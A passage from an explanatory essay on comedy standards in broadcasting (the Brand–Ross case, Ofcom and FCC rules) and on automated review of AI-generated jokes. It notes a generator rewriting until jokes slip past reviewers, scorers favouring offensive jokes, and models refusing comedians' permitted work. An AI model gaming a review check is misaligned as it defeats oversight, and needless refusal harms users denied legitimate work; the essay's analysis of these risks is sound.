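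Under one set of BBC guidance for radio, a BBC executive producer or editor must hear the final version of any high-risk programme before confirming that it is fit to broadcast. This applies even when the programme is finished outside office hours and the approver has to confirm by email.

The Media Reform Coalition's *BBC Editorial Guidelines Consultation* (2018), a campaign group's response to a draft of the guidelines, objects to the whole system of referral. Writing about political material, the group argued that referral puts programme-makers under managers who are socially remote from the audience, which can lead to a risk-averse culture. It wanted programme-makers or commissioners to decide, with senior editors doing little more than clarifying the policy. Some of this applies to comedy too, since a manager may be blamed for approving a bad joke but hardly ever for rejecting a good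 one. But the group's alternative puts a lot of trust in the people closest to the programme, much as Radio 2 did in 2008.

### The Brand and Ross broadcast

Radio 2's managers had always regarded *The Russell Brand Show*, a late Saturday programme of comic conversation, as high risk. In May 2008 they stopped making it in-house and gave it to Vanity Projects, a company that Brand partly owned. The executive producer there was a senior figure at the agency that represented Brand. No senior BBC editor worked on the series. The BBC lent Vanity Projects a producer for two days a week, and he had been on the show for only about a month when the trouble started. His contract required him to follow the company's instructions, but his managers at Radio 2 relied on him to protect the BBC's standards.

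That same month, an independent evaluation for the BBC welcomed the higher profile of its list of "managed risk" programmes, but warned that the decisions of the BBC's new editorial board would reduce risk only if they reached the "shop floor". Radio 2 had not formally recorded Brand's show as high risk, yet in June its Controller, Lesley Douglas, told an Ofcom hearing about an earlier Brand programme that compliance at the station was "very, very, very high".

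On 15 October Brand recorded a show with Jonathan Ross as co-host. The actor Andrew Sachs was due to join by telephone as a guest. Before the recording, the producer advised Brand not to mention his association with Sachs's granddaughter, Georgina Baillie. Sachs could not take the call, so the presenters left a series of messages on his answerphone, and Ross shouted out that Brand had had sex with her. They kept returning to the subject over the two hours, and ended with a song of mock apology that described sexual acts.

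The producer telephoned Sachs afterwards and believed he had obtained consent, but Sachs understood that the BBC would edit the material. Nobody contacted Baillie. Radio 2's Head of Compliance listened to extracts, and the Controller, who was away from the office, emailed her agreement without listening to the material. When the show went out on 18 October, no senior manager at the station had heard all of it. The Controller and the Head of Compliance later disagreed about whose job it had been to listen to the whole show.

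Under the BBC's procedures, the executive producer should have signed a compliance form before the broadcast. Instead, the producer filled it in himself and submitted it three days afterwards. He reported offensive language, sexual content and a surreptitious recording, but wrote that the show did not need the Controller's prior approval. He mentioned the answerphone messages only to say that Sachs had cleared them. The BBC told Ofcom that he seemed to have been more concerned about strong language. He was checking for the easiest problem to find, and a manager reading the form would not have learned that two men had spent much of the programme humiliating a woman who wasn't there.

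At first the BBC received two complaints about the broadcast, and Ofcom received none. On 23 October Sachs's agent emailed a complaint to the Controller, who did not see it until the evening of the 26th. On the 25th, Brand played the song again in full on his live show. Newspapers reported the story, and by the Monday another 546 people had complained to the BBC. The BBC's total eventually reached 42,851, and 1,939 people complained to Ofcom. Brand, the Controller and the Head of Compliance all resigned, and the BBC suspended Ross for twelve weeks.

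The BBC argued that two complaints showed the regular audience had not been very offended. This may be true, since people who listened to Brand expected sexual jokes, and many of the later complainants had probably read about the show without hearing it. But the listeners' tolerance was a poor guide to whether the BBC should have broadcast details of Baillie's sex life without asking her. Ofcom's sanctions committee gave the number of complaints some weight, and said it did not have to measure exactly how much offence the programme caused.

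The committee found six flaws in Radio 2's system. Three concerned the executive producer, whose role was unclear and who had not taken the BBC's compliance course or signed the forms. The others were the producer's conflict of interest, the lack of proactive testing of the checks, and confusion about who at the BBC was supervising the show. At the hearing in March 2009, the BBC said that to the best of its knowledge the executive producer had taken the course, but two days later it wrote to say that he had not.

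Ofcom fined the BBC £80,000 for invading the privacy of Sachs and Baillie and £70,000 for the offence to the public. Prosser (2009), in *Regulator Imposes Record Fine on BBC for Offensive Material*, calls the £150,000 total a record, but it was not a record for British broadcasting, because Ofcom had fined the radio station Kiss FM £175,000 in 2006. Ofcom treated it as an aggravating factor that the BBC had recorded the first show in advance and so had plenty of time to edit it. Ofcom's committee also noted that the decision had not been difficult. Almost anyone at the BBC who had listened to the whole recording and had the power to stop it would probably have done so.

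The BBC then introduced independent spot checks, new rules for outside production companies and a register of high-risk radio programmes that the Controller reviews every week. Outside companies have caused problems for it since, in documentaries as well as comedy. According to The Talent Manager's *Compliance rules tightened for high risk BBC news docs*, three people at Hoyo Films knew that the child narrator of its documentary was the son of a man who held a post in Hamas, but nobody told the BBC. An internal BBC report put most of the blame on Hoyo, but also criticised the BBC's team for not pursuing questions Hoyo had left unanswered.

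### What an AI producer could copy

The easiest thing to copy is the separation between the people who make a show and the people who review it. Helffrich worked for NBC, not for Steve Allen. An AI company could likewise have its reviewers report to someone other than the head of the comedy channel, and not tie their pay to audience size. They would still be the company's employees, so they could do little to stop it if it was determined to publish something. But they would not be in the position of Brand's producer, who felt he had to put forward whatever the presenters wanted to keep.

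Notes that propose a rewrite should work even better with a generator than with a human writer. If Helffrich's Santa sketch came from a generator, a reviewer could write, "Make him an office worker in a Santa suit, and have someone call him Kevin." The generator would produce a new version in seconds, without anyone phoning the president of the network.

However, the generator might retry too many times. Scheer's team found by experiment that Fox would accept "bone" and "hump". A generator that kept rewriting until something passed could run the same experiment thousands of times, and many of the jokes that passed would be ones the reviewers had failed to understand. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts. After two or three failed rewrites, the system could drop the joke or send it to a person.

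Someone should also have the job of arguing for the jokes. Franken's appeal to the president of NBC was useful because he explained what the line meant when that character said it. A generator could defend any joke on request, including the bad ones, so a reviewer would learn much less from its arguments. A human comedy editor who knew the show could do the job instead.

Named approvers are harder to use at volume. A channel that runs around the clock produces 168 hours of material a week, more than any senior manager can watch. The company would have to save its approvers for risky items, as the BBC does, and would need a reliable way to identify those items. Radio 2 relied on the producer's opinion, and he wrote that no approval was necessary. Basing referral on facts would be safer, because nobody would have to admit that their own joke is a problem. A rule that sent every joke about a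 named private person or minor official to a human approver would have caught the Brand recording. It would also catch the joke about the town councillor's walk, because the approver would at least have a reason to look him up.

Software could prevent some of Radio 2's other mistakes. It could block an item's release until the form was complete and an approver had signed it, so nobody could send the form in three days late. It could also check that the approver had played the recording to the end, but it could not make them pay attention. Someone with 400 items to approve in a morning would soon give them as little attention as the Controller did when approving by email, so the number of referrals has to stay small enough for a person to consider each one.

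An AI company could also review an established series less closely than a new one, as the networks came to do. The networks could relax because a sitcom usually keeps many of its writers from week to week. Replacing the model behind a generator in effect changes the entire writing staff overnight, even though the characters keep their names and voices. After such a change, the company should check every episode again until the reviewers know what the new model tends to get wrong.

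## Using software to review generated jokes

A senior manager can consider only a limited number of doubtful jokes in a day. A company that generates thousands of jokes a day therefore needs software to choose which ones the manager sees and to approve or reject the rest without anyone reading them.

### From several candidates to one verdict

Most jokes a generator writes are not very good, so a typical pipeline has it write several for the same topic or setup. A scorer, usually another AI model, rates how funny each one is and keeps the best. The reviewing model can then pass that joke, block it, return it for a rewrite or send it to a person.

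*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a working version of the first half, entered in a research competition. A planner sets out the premise and how the punchline should work. A writer then produces between 4 and 12 candidates, and simple checks remove any that run too long, leave out a required word or open with a cliché such as "Turns out...". A language model scores the rest on five criteria, including surprise, specificity and the punchiness of the last clause. Only one criterion, "benign violation quality", has much to do with standards. It comes from a theory that people laugh when something breaks a norm without seeming harmful. A joke that scored badly on it could presumably make up the points with a high score for surprise.

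It would be better to review all the candidate jokes before picking the funniest than to review only the one picked. Suppose a topical show wants a joke about a late train, and one of five candidates blames the driver's nationality. If the scorer runs first and ranks that joke highest, the other four are discarded before the reviewing model checks any of them, and blocking the joke leaves no replacement. Reviewing all five takes five times as many checks, but each needs little computing power, and the show can use the funniest joke that passes.

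### What a funniness score rewards

A scorer can learn to prefer offensive jokes from its training data, even if nobody intended it to. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. They began with about 540,000 jokes from Reddit, kept those that a classifier marked as stereotypical, and cut off the punchlines. They discarded any setup that itself contained a stereotype and sampled 10,000 of the remaining, harmless-looking setups. Each model wrote five endings for each setup. In another condition, the researchers told the models to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, such as Robin Williams or Bob Hope. In total, the models wrote about 15 million jokes.

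The researchers judged the jokes using small models, each with one task, including a humour scorer trained on Reddit users' upvotes. They also used a general-purpose language model to rate each joke on three-point scales, such as not funny, amusing or hilarious.

Both methods tended to rate nastier jokes as funnier. When the researchers kept the funniest of the five endings, as a comedy pipeline would, humour scores averaged across the models were up to 7% higher for stereotypical jokes and about 6% higher for toxic (abusive or hateful) ones. In individual models, the gaps reached 10% for stereotypical jokes and 20% for toxic ones. The language model rated 81% of the strongly stereotypical jokes as hilarious, compared with 69% of those without a stereotype. However, humour correlated only weakly with toxicity (0.21) and stereotypes (0.10), so plenty of inoffensive jokes also scored well.

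The comedian personas made the output somewhat worse. By the classifier's count, the share of stereotypical jokes rose from 55% to 59% and the share of toxic ones from 71% to 76%. An AI comedy channel will almost certainly give its performer a persona, so it should test the jokes with that persona in use. Asking for clean material had a limited effect. When the researchers added "without being offensive" to the instructions, one Mistral model's share of stereotypical jokes fell from 61% to 44%, but its share of toxic ones fell only from 27% to 26%.

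The scorers may have learned this preference from people. Dogra and colleagues also looked at satirical headlines that human readers had rated. Among GPT-4's headlines, 21% of the ones readers found funny contained a stereotype, compared with 9% of the ones they didn't. This is weak evidence because there were fewer than a hundred headlines for each model, but it fits with a scorer that learned from upvotes.

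Even a mild preference for offensive jokes matters more as the number of candidates grows. If 1% of candidates are unacceptable and the scorer ignores offence, then 1% of the winners will be unacceptable too. If the scorer picked an unacceptable joke whenever there was one, the figure would be nearly 5% with five candidates and 11% with twelve. The scorers in this research were nowhere near that bad, but a company that asks for more candidates to get funnier jokes should expect more of the winners to be offensive.

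None of the percentages describe ordinary use, so someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday limerick should not expect a stereotype 55% of the time. The largest of the six models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All the setups came from jokes that originally ended in a stereotype, and a setup written for a joke about a drunken Irishman is likely to lead a model to the same stereotype. The researchers also used the same stereotype classifier to choose the jokes and to judge the results.

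### Two judges, two answers

The most worrying result for anyone who wants to automate review is that the judges disagreed. On the same jokes, without personas, the specialised classifier marked 71% as toxic and the language model marked 35%, so they classified at least 36 of every 100 jokes differently. A company that used the classifier would block about twice as many jokes as one that used the language model, even if both companies had identical rules.

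It isn't clear which judge was more accurate. The classifier's figure looks high, but language models' judgments can be just as odd. In the headline test, a language-model judge marked more than 80% of the original, serious headlines as toxic, perhaps because the news in them was unpleasant. A reviewing model that marked jokes as toxic because of their subjects would be useless for topical comedy.

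Finding out which judge is right requires asking people. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) had seven volunteers label thousands of jokes as safe or harmful and separate explicit harm, which is obvious at once, from implicit harm, which the reader has to work out. In one implicit joke, which contains no word that a filter would flag, a man says his wife is like treasure because you'd need a map and a shovel to find her.

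OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90% of the explicitly harmful jokes and 88% of the implicitly harmful ones in a set of 2,000 English text jokes. Its overall accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe jokes. That is a good result for a model from December 2025, and newer ones may do better. On English memes, it caught 89% of the explicit harm but only 50% of the implicit harm. On short videos, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most implicit harm, at 67%. A company that checks only the script of an AI sitcom may therefore miss harm that depends on the picture.

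A newer model can also be a worse reviewer. Gemini 3 Pro caught 65% of the implicit English text jokes, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 76%. After reading the outputs, the researchers thought the newer model often treated harmful jokes as harmless fun. A company should therefore keep a fixed set of labelled jokes and retest the reviewing model on them whenever its supplier changes the model.

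"Accuracy" here means agreement with seven people, all native Arabic speakers, five of whom lived in the Middle East and North Africa. Their standard was stricter than most comedy shows would want. Many late-night shows would broadcast a joke about a student who takes Viagra before an exam because his professor told him to study hard, but this group marked it as explicitly harmful.

Agreement is harder to reach when the meaning of a word depends on who says it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' agreement with these labels ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 overall, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.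 They did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black communities. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its makers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, so this was not quite a fair test. Several of the other systems, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

Models' judgments of jokes depend partly on who is speaking. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models were more tolerant of jokes about sex or wealth when the person responding belonged to the group the joke was about, but treated jokes about race as sensitive regardless of who spoke or listened.

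Telling a small reviewing model whose view to take doesn't reliably solve this. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) asked five small open models how a person of a given race, age, gender, education or occupation would rate a text, and compared the answers with real people's ratings. For offensiveness, mentioning race brought two models' answers closer to those ratings. None of the descriptions did so for the other three, and adding age or gender often made the match worse. Asking models of this size to answer as different people therefore can't replace a survey like Ofcom's, which had 4,289 participants.

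### The good jokes it stops

Comedians writing with chatbots ran into false alarms early. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues held workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard and then discussed the experience. One had asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. Another pointed out that the model would write one from the perspective of a white man. A third wrote dark material, and the model stopped helping, apparently because it treated the material as a sign that the writer was suicidal.

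Participants complained that the filtering erased minority groups and their perspectives, which they called a form of censorship. Some also objected that the models removed offensive material before they could explore it and cut it themselves. Most of the group found the jokes bland and biased, like "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

Those models are long out of date, and refusals now seem to be more of an occasional nuisance. In *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 stand-up comedians at a theatre with shows in Chinese and English. Of those who used AI, 31% had encountered a safety refusal, and only 6% encountered them often. It would be rash to call this a trend, because the percentages imply only about 35 AI users, who mostly wanted help polishing scripts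 they had already written, while Mirowski's group was trying out new material.

False alarms are also more common on some subjects than others. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, includes harmless questions that merely sound risky. Models refused 16% of those about hate and discrimination and 13% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3% of those about illegal activities. These were questions rather than jokes, but satirists write far more about discrimination and politics than about how to commit crimes. Models can also mistake ordinary mockery for abuse. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), a study of YouTube comments, a GPT model screening for cyberbullying flagged the mild insult "Can't sing for nothing!!!!"

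A stricter reviewing model generally rejects more harmless material too. *SSP-Bench* found a strong correlation, 0.84, between how reliably models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. Relaxing the rules, however, can make a model more lenient toward hateful material. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a moderation model, that reclaimed slurs were allowed, it gave lower harm scores to the reclaimed uses, as intended, but also to the hateful ones.

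A reviewing model with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% might therefore block 1% of the jokes about dogs and 16% of the jokes about race. If nobody checked the blocked jokes, the channel would gradually shift from jokes about race towards jokes about dogs.

### The work left for people

These error rates affect how much work a reviewing model leaves for people. Suppose a company generates 100,000 jokes a day, of which 1% are unacceptable. Its reviewing model flags 95% of the unacceptable jokes and 5% of the acceptable ones, and a person spends two minutes on each flagged joke. The last column repeats the calculation with twice as many unacceptable jokes.

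| | 1% unacceptable | 2% unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable jokes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 950 | 1,900 |
| Missed | 50 | 100 |
| Acceptable jokes flagged | 4,950 | 4,900 |
| Total flagged | 5,900 | 6,800 |
| Human reading time | 197 hours | 227 hours |

These rates are made up, but the two minutes are realistic. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, assumed that three people would each check a tweet at a rate of 100 an hour, or 1.8 minutes of labour per tweet. Reading for 197 hours a day would take 25 people working eight hours each without a break. Allowing for weekends, the company would need about 35 people, the size of Stockton Helffrich's entire staff at NBC in 1957. At the $20 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assumed, the reading would cost about $1.4 million a year.

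Most of that money would pay for reading acceptable jokes, since only 950 of the 5,900 flagged items, or about one in six, are unacceptable. Acceptable jokes are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces a large number of errors. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of items staff have to read from 5,900 to 1,940, which would take 65 hours. Catching a few more of the bad jokes would hardly change the workload.

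This also makes the length of the queue a poor measure of the jokes' quality. When the share of unacceptable jokes doubles, so do the misses, but the staff's workload rises by only 15%. A scorer slightly biased toward offensive material could easily cause that doubling, and a manager who watched only the queue might attribute the extra work to a busy day.

Real reviewing models would probably do somewhat worse than the example. At the error rates that Sharshar and colleagues' results imply for GPT-5.2 on English text, the company would miss about 115 unacceptable jokes and flag about 8,400 items, which would take 280 hours to read. The company's standard would differ from theirs, so it would have to measure its own error rates.

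Sorting the queue by software score can save time. Tonneau and colleagues had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets and then tested software on them. No cut-off score caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging a large amount of harmless material. But the software ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% by score. A comedy company could have its staff start with the highest-scoring jokes and read as far down the list as time allows. If the same held for jokes, reading the top 3,200 would take about 107 hours and find half the bad ones.

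A comedy company could also discard every joke the reviewing model flags, since nobody minds losing a generated joke. Twitter didn't have this option because people wrote the tweets and might be upset if theirs disappeared. The company would still have 94,100 jokes a day, which is enough for most uses, and no human would have to read anything. This is probably the sensible choice for a small channel, but it would discard a much larger share of jokes about race and politics than of jokes about dogs. To see what it was losing, the company could have someone read a random 300 of the discarded jokes each day, which would take ten hours.

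Neither approach would catch the 50 misses, because they are not in the queue that people read. To find them, the company would have to sample what it has released or wait for complaints.

### Whether a second model would help

Adding a second reviewing model could reduce the misses. If it also caught 95% of unacceptable jokes, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would catch all but two or three of the 50. It would also nearly double the number of false alarms. But if both models missed the same jokes, all 50 would still get through.

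AI models seem to have similar tastes in comedy, even when different companies make them. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, play *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. Each model saw ten cards from a round that a person had already played online. The models picked the same card as the person 13–18% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. Pairs of models picked the same card 21–45% of the time.

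People disagree about what is funny, so the models' low agreement with them is less of a problem than it looks. A simple program that always chose the most popular card matched the human players only 19% of the time. The agreement between models is harder to dismiss. All five models chose jokes about bodies more often than people did, and jokes about politics and identity less often. Part of the agreement came from habits unrelated to humour, such as a preference for cards in certain positions on the list.

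This test measured what models find funny, so it doesn't show that they miss the same offensive jokes. It does suggest that buying the reviewing model from a different company is not enough to make it independent, though it is still worth doing. Before choosing a judge for its joke-writing system, *HumorGen* (2026) checked whether candidates favoured output from their own model family, and it kept a judge from another family to test the final rankings. A comedy company could also measure the overlap directly by planting 200 jokes that people have already judged unacceptable and counting how many get past both models.

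The riskiest combination is a generator and a reviewer built on the same underlying model. If that model doesn't recognize a phrase as an old racial insult, the generator may write it and the reviewer may approve it for the same reason. The producer of Russell Brand's radio show was too close to the presenters to protect the BBC from them, but unlike such a model, he knew what their words meant.

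The best argument for software is that it treats like cases alike. Networks sometimes let a joke through because the writer was unpleasant on the phone, which wouldn't affect a classifier. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Tonneau's annotators, who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, scored only 0.50 on an agreement scale like the one Chance and Chang used. By contrast, when Chance and Chang ran each post three times, three of the models gave nearly identical reasons every time.

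However, that was with identical inputs. When Fettach and colleagues shuffled the order of the ten cards, the models repeated their own choice only 50–63% of the time. A human judge would presumably be less affected by the order. Choosing among ten jokes is also a harder test of consistency than passing or blocking one, so a company should run its own check, for example by changing the characters' names to see whether the verdict changes. People can also be consistent if they have a clear rule. Sharshar's seven volunteers agreed 92% of the time on whether a text joke was harmful.

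Software's consistency is most useful after someone has found a mistake. The company can correct the reviewing model, rerun last month's jokes and see exactly which verdicts change. Nobody could do that with a department of 35 people. Until then, consistency is a disadvantage, because a reviewing model that doesn't know the pun in "winter draws on" will probably pass it every time. A tired producer might fail to hear "drawers" one evening but catch it the next.

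## Judging a joke by its context

British and American regulators both judge an offensive joke by its context as well as its words, although their tests differ in scope and in law. An AI company would have to give its reviewing model most of that context, and part of it doesn't exist for some machine-made jokes.

### Ofcom's eight factors

Rule 2.3 of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires broadcasters to make sure that the context justifies any material that may cause offence. The rule covers much more than swearing. Ofcom's *Section two* (2021), the chapter of the code that contains it, mentions violence, humiliation, distress, violation of human dignity and discriminatory treatment, among other things. It then lists eight factors that make up context:

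1. the editorial content of the programme or series
2. the service that carries it
3. the time of broadcast
4. the programmes scheduled before and after it
5. how much harm or offence this sort of material is likely to cause
6. the likely size and make-up of the audience, and what it expects
7. how far the broadcaster can tell the audience what is coming
8. the effect on people who come across the material unawares

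The list is open-ended, so Ofcom can consider factors that aren't on it. The rule also requires the broadcaster to justify any joke that has the potential to offend, and saying that nobody was harmed isn't enough.

The BBC's *Section 5*, the harm and offence chapter of its 2025 guidelines, has a longer list in paragraph 5.4.4, which includes most of the same factors and adds some practical ones. Producers should ask whether the material clashes with what audiences expect of the performer, writer, slot or title, as a filthy late-night sketch would with a children's presenter in it. They should also check for religious festivals and the anniversaries of major events, and remember that a joke already circulating elsewhere may still seem gratuitous when the BBC repeats it. The BBC warns that the factors "will not necessarily carry equal weight", but doesn't say which ones matter most.

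Ofcom's *Section three* has separate rules against hate speech (Rule 3.2) and abusive or derogatory treatment of individuals, groups, religions or communities (Rule 3.3), unless the context justifies it. Ofcom says there is "likely to be editorial justification" for challenging or extreme views in drama, comedy and satire, if the audience would expect them and there is sufficient context. The greater the risk of harm or offence, the more justification the material needs. Ofcom also considers the status of the people who appear and whether anyone challenges what they say.

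These rules therefore give comedy extra room but don't exempt it. In *All in the Family*, Archie Bunker's son-in-law regularly challenged his views. A stand-up playing a bigot has nobody on stage to argue back, so the act itself has to make clear to the audience that the bigot is the butt of the joke.

Context has a smaller role under Rule 3.1, which deals with incitement to crime. Ofcom considers context when deciding whether material is likely to encourage a crime, but if the material is likely to do so, no context can justify broadcasting it.

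### The American indecency test

The FCC's power over indecency comes from a federal criminal law, section 1464 of Title 18 of the US Code, which prohibits obscene, indecent or profane language on the airwaves. The FCC calls material indecent if, in context, it describes or depicts sexual or excretory organs or activities in a way that is patently offensive by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium. It first decides whether the material is about sex or excretion, then whether it is patently offensive. Under its 2001 guidance, the second decision depends mainly on how explicit the material is, whether it dwells on the subject, and whether it is there to pander, titillate or shock.

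The FCC worked out this definition in the George Carlin case. At about 2 p.m. on 30 October 1973, the New York radio station WBAI, owned by the Pacifica Foundation, played a 12-minute recording in which Carlin lists the words nobody can say on the air and then says them repeatedly, in many combinations. A man who had heard it in his car with his young son complained to the FCC. Pacifica replied that it had played the recording during a programme about attitudes to language, had warned listeners beforehand and knew of no other complaint. The FCC didn't fine the station, but it put the ruling on the station's licence file so that it could use it if there were further complaints.

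In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's ruling by five votes to four. Justice Stevens reasoned that broadcasts reach people in their own homes and can be heard even by children too young to read. The warning didn't solve the problem, he wrote, because listeners tune in and out. He called context all-important and mentioned the time of day, the programme's content and audience, and the differences between radio and television. The Court left open whether the FCC could punish an occasional expletive, for instance in a televised Elizabethan comedy.

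Ofcom's list includes most of these considerations, but its rule applies to every kind of offence at any hour. The American test applies to far less material. Under that test, a racist or cruel joke isn't indecent unless it also involves sex or excretion, and the test applies only to broadcast stations during the hours when children are likely to be in the audience.

The two tests also rest on different law. The First Amendment protects indecent speech, and *Pacifica* lets the FCC restrict it only because of the way broadcasting reaches people. In Britain, Parliament told Ofcom to protect the public from offensive material in general. The right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights limits what Ofcom can do, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society. Ofcom also commissions surveys of public opinion, while the FCC's commissioners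 decide for themselves what an average viewer or listener would find patently offensive.

*Pacifica* would be a poor basis for regulating a chatbot's jokes, since someone who asks for a dirty limerick has chosen to receive it. The Supreme Court declined to extend the case to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), partly because people online seldom came across indecent material by accident. That was a fair description of the web at the time, but it is less true of a feed that plays the next clip automatically.

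### What settled the British cases

In December 2010 Channel 4 broadcast an episode of *Frankie Boyle's Tramadol Nights* in which Boyle joked about the disabled eight-year-old son of the model Katie Price. In one joke, Price and her former husband were fighting over custody of the boy, and the loser would have to keep him. Most of Ofcom's factors favoured Channel 4. The show went out at 10pm with a warning, the channel's legal remit includes experiment, and viewers knew Boyle for this kind of material. Channel 4's chief executive had approved the jokes in advance. The channel argued that they satirised Price's habit of living her family life in public.

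Ofcom found a breach of Rule 2.3 in April 2011. It decided that the humour came from the disabilities of a real, identifiable child who had not chosen to be in the public eye. The degree of offence outweighed the late hour, the warning and Boyle's reputation combined. If each factor had counted equally, the jokes would have passed easily. Channel 4's satirical purpose didn't help its case because it was hard to find in the jokes themselves.

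In the same year Ofcom cleared *Top Gear*, the BBC motoring show, after its presenters described Mexicans as lazy, feckless and flatulent. The remarks went out at 8pm on a Sunday, a less favourable time than Boyle's. Ofcom based its decision on the audience's expectations. It noted that the presenters had mocked many nationalities over the years, and thought regular viewers would recognise the exaggeration. It surely helped that the target was a country of more than 100 million people rather than one boy.

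The BBC and Ofcom agreed that Jo Brand's joke on *Heresy*, a Radio 4 panel show, shouldn't be taken literally, but they disagreed about whether that made it acceptable. In June 2019, after protesters had thrown milkshakes at several politicians, Brand asked why anyone would bother with a milkshake when they could get some battery acid. She immediately added that this was purely a fantasy and that she wasn't going to do it. The BBC's complaints unit accepted that she had not been inciting violence, but it partly upheld the complaints because it thought the remark went beyond what was appropriate for a Radio 4 comedy show. Ofcom agreed that the remark could offend people but cleared it, taking into account what listeners expected from *Heresy*, where guests argue against received opinion, and how quickly Brand had made clear that she didn't mean it.

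A joke can also lose its justification later. PinkNews' *Broadcast regulator* (2016) reported that Ofcom had ruled against a repeat of a 2008 comedy sketch containing transphobic jokes, although the sketch had passed when it first aired. The words had not changed, so either public standards had shifted or the repeat had a less suitable setting.

In the most recent case, which had little to do with offence, Ofcom upheld a complaint in August 2026 about a joke by the comedian Stewart Lee on a Radio 4 satire show. The joke was about a former Conservative adviser who had also been a campaign manager for the TaxPayers' Alliance, a lobbying group. In *Ofcom won’t touch GB News*, Lee (2026) admits he speculated "groundlessly" about who backed the group and says Ofcom was right to rule against him. He is more worried about the consequences, because he thinks Ofcom is in effect demanding a right of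 reply for jokes, which would be difficult to arrange for an off-the-cuff remark.

By Lee's account, he got something wrong about a real person. Ofcom has separate rules for fairness, and being on a satire show did not excuse the error. A company could therefore work carefully through all eight factors and still publish a joke it should have stopped. The risk is higher with a generator, which can invent a false detail about a real adviser as fluently as it repeats a true one.

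### How the factors apply to a generator

Ofcom has already adapted its list for material that has no schedule. Its code for the BBC's online output, published as a draft in July 2026, leaves out the service, the time of broadcast and the neighbouring programmes, which Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) says matter only to broadcasters with a timetable. Ofcom proposed replacing them with the item's format, how people encounter it, its age and how long it stays available. It pointed out that people find online material through searches, shared posts and autoplaying feeds, often as a fragment of something longer. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 19 November, gives its decision on the code. That code applies only to the BBC, but SCL's *Ofcom consults on new content and accessibility standards for streaming services* reports that a separate draft code would also require streaming services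 to justify offence by its context.

Machine-made comedy comes in more forms than either code deals with, so the original eight factors are still the best place to start.

A continuous AI sitcom has editorial content in the ordinary sense, because somebody has decided what the show is about, but a chatbot's joke has hardly any beyond the user's request. If a user asks for a rude limerick for a friend's 50th birthday, the request specifies the format, the purpose and the target. A model reviewing the limerick should be given the request too.

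A company that runs its own channel can easily identify the service a joke is for. This is harder for a company that supplies a generator to other businesses, since the same model may write jokes for a children's app and for a late-night stream. The service can't be worked out from the joke itself, so the business that runs the app has to pass this information on.

The time of broadcast loses most of its meaning when people can watch whenever they like, and Ofcom doesn't apply this criterion to on-demand programmes. But dates still matter. A harmless sketch about a stuck lift may become horrible a day later if people have died in one. A generator whose training ended months ago won't have information about the accident unless someone supplies it. In a private conversation, the important date may be a personal one, such as the anniversary of a parent's death.

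A chatbot's closest equivalent to neighbouring programmes is the rest of the conversation. If a user has just described a miscarriage, a joke about babies that would normally be fine is a terrible choice. The company can check for this because it has the whole conversation, but it can't do so for clips on social media, where the platform decides what plays before and after them. Ofcom accepted in its consultation that even the BBC may have no control over a platform's recommendation system.

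Ofcom's word ratings give some idea of how much offence a joke is likely to cause, but they don't help with a joke like Boyle's, where the offence depended on who the boy was. The company needs facts about anyone a joke names, particularly whether they are a child and whether they chose public life.

A chatbot's clearest advantage over a broadcaster is in judging the likely audience. A broadcaster has to guess what two million people expect, while a chatbot has one person's expectations in writing and may also know that person's age. Ofcom's latest research supports giving some weight to those expectations. It found that people tolerated offensive language more readily on video-on-demand services, where they have more choice and control over what they watch. Someone who asks a chatbot for a particular joke has about as much of that control as anyone can have.

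But a user can only consent for themselves, so a request for a savage roast of a colleague doesn't mean the colleague has agreed to it. The size of the audience can also be misleading. If a chatbot tells the same joke about the same councillor to 50,000 people in separate conversations, each conversation has an audience of one, but the councillor is no better off than if it had aired on television.

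Software can easily attach a warning to any joke, but protecting people who come across one unawares is much harder. The nearest precedent is probably the trailer. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) points out that viewers cannot choose whether to see a trailer, so a broadcaster should normally give advance information before showing a challenging one in the middle of a dissimilar programme. Viewers don't choose each clip in a feed either, and they have probably just been watching something else. An AI company that posts clips should judge each one with that in mind.

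### Who is speaking, and why

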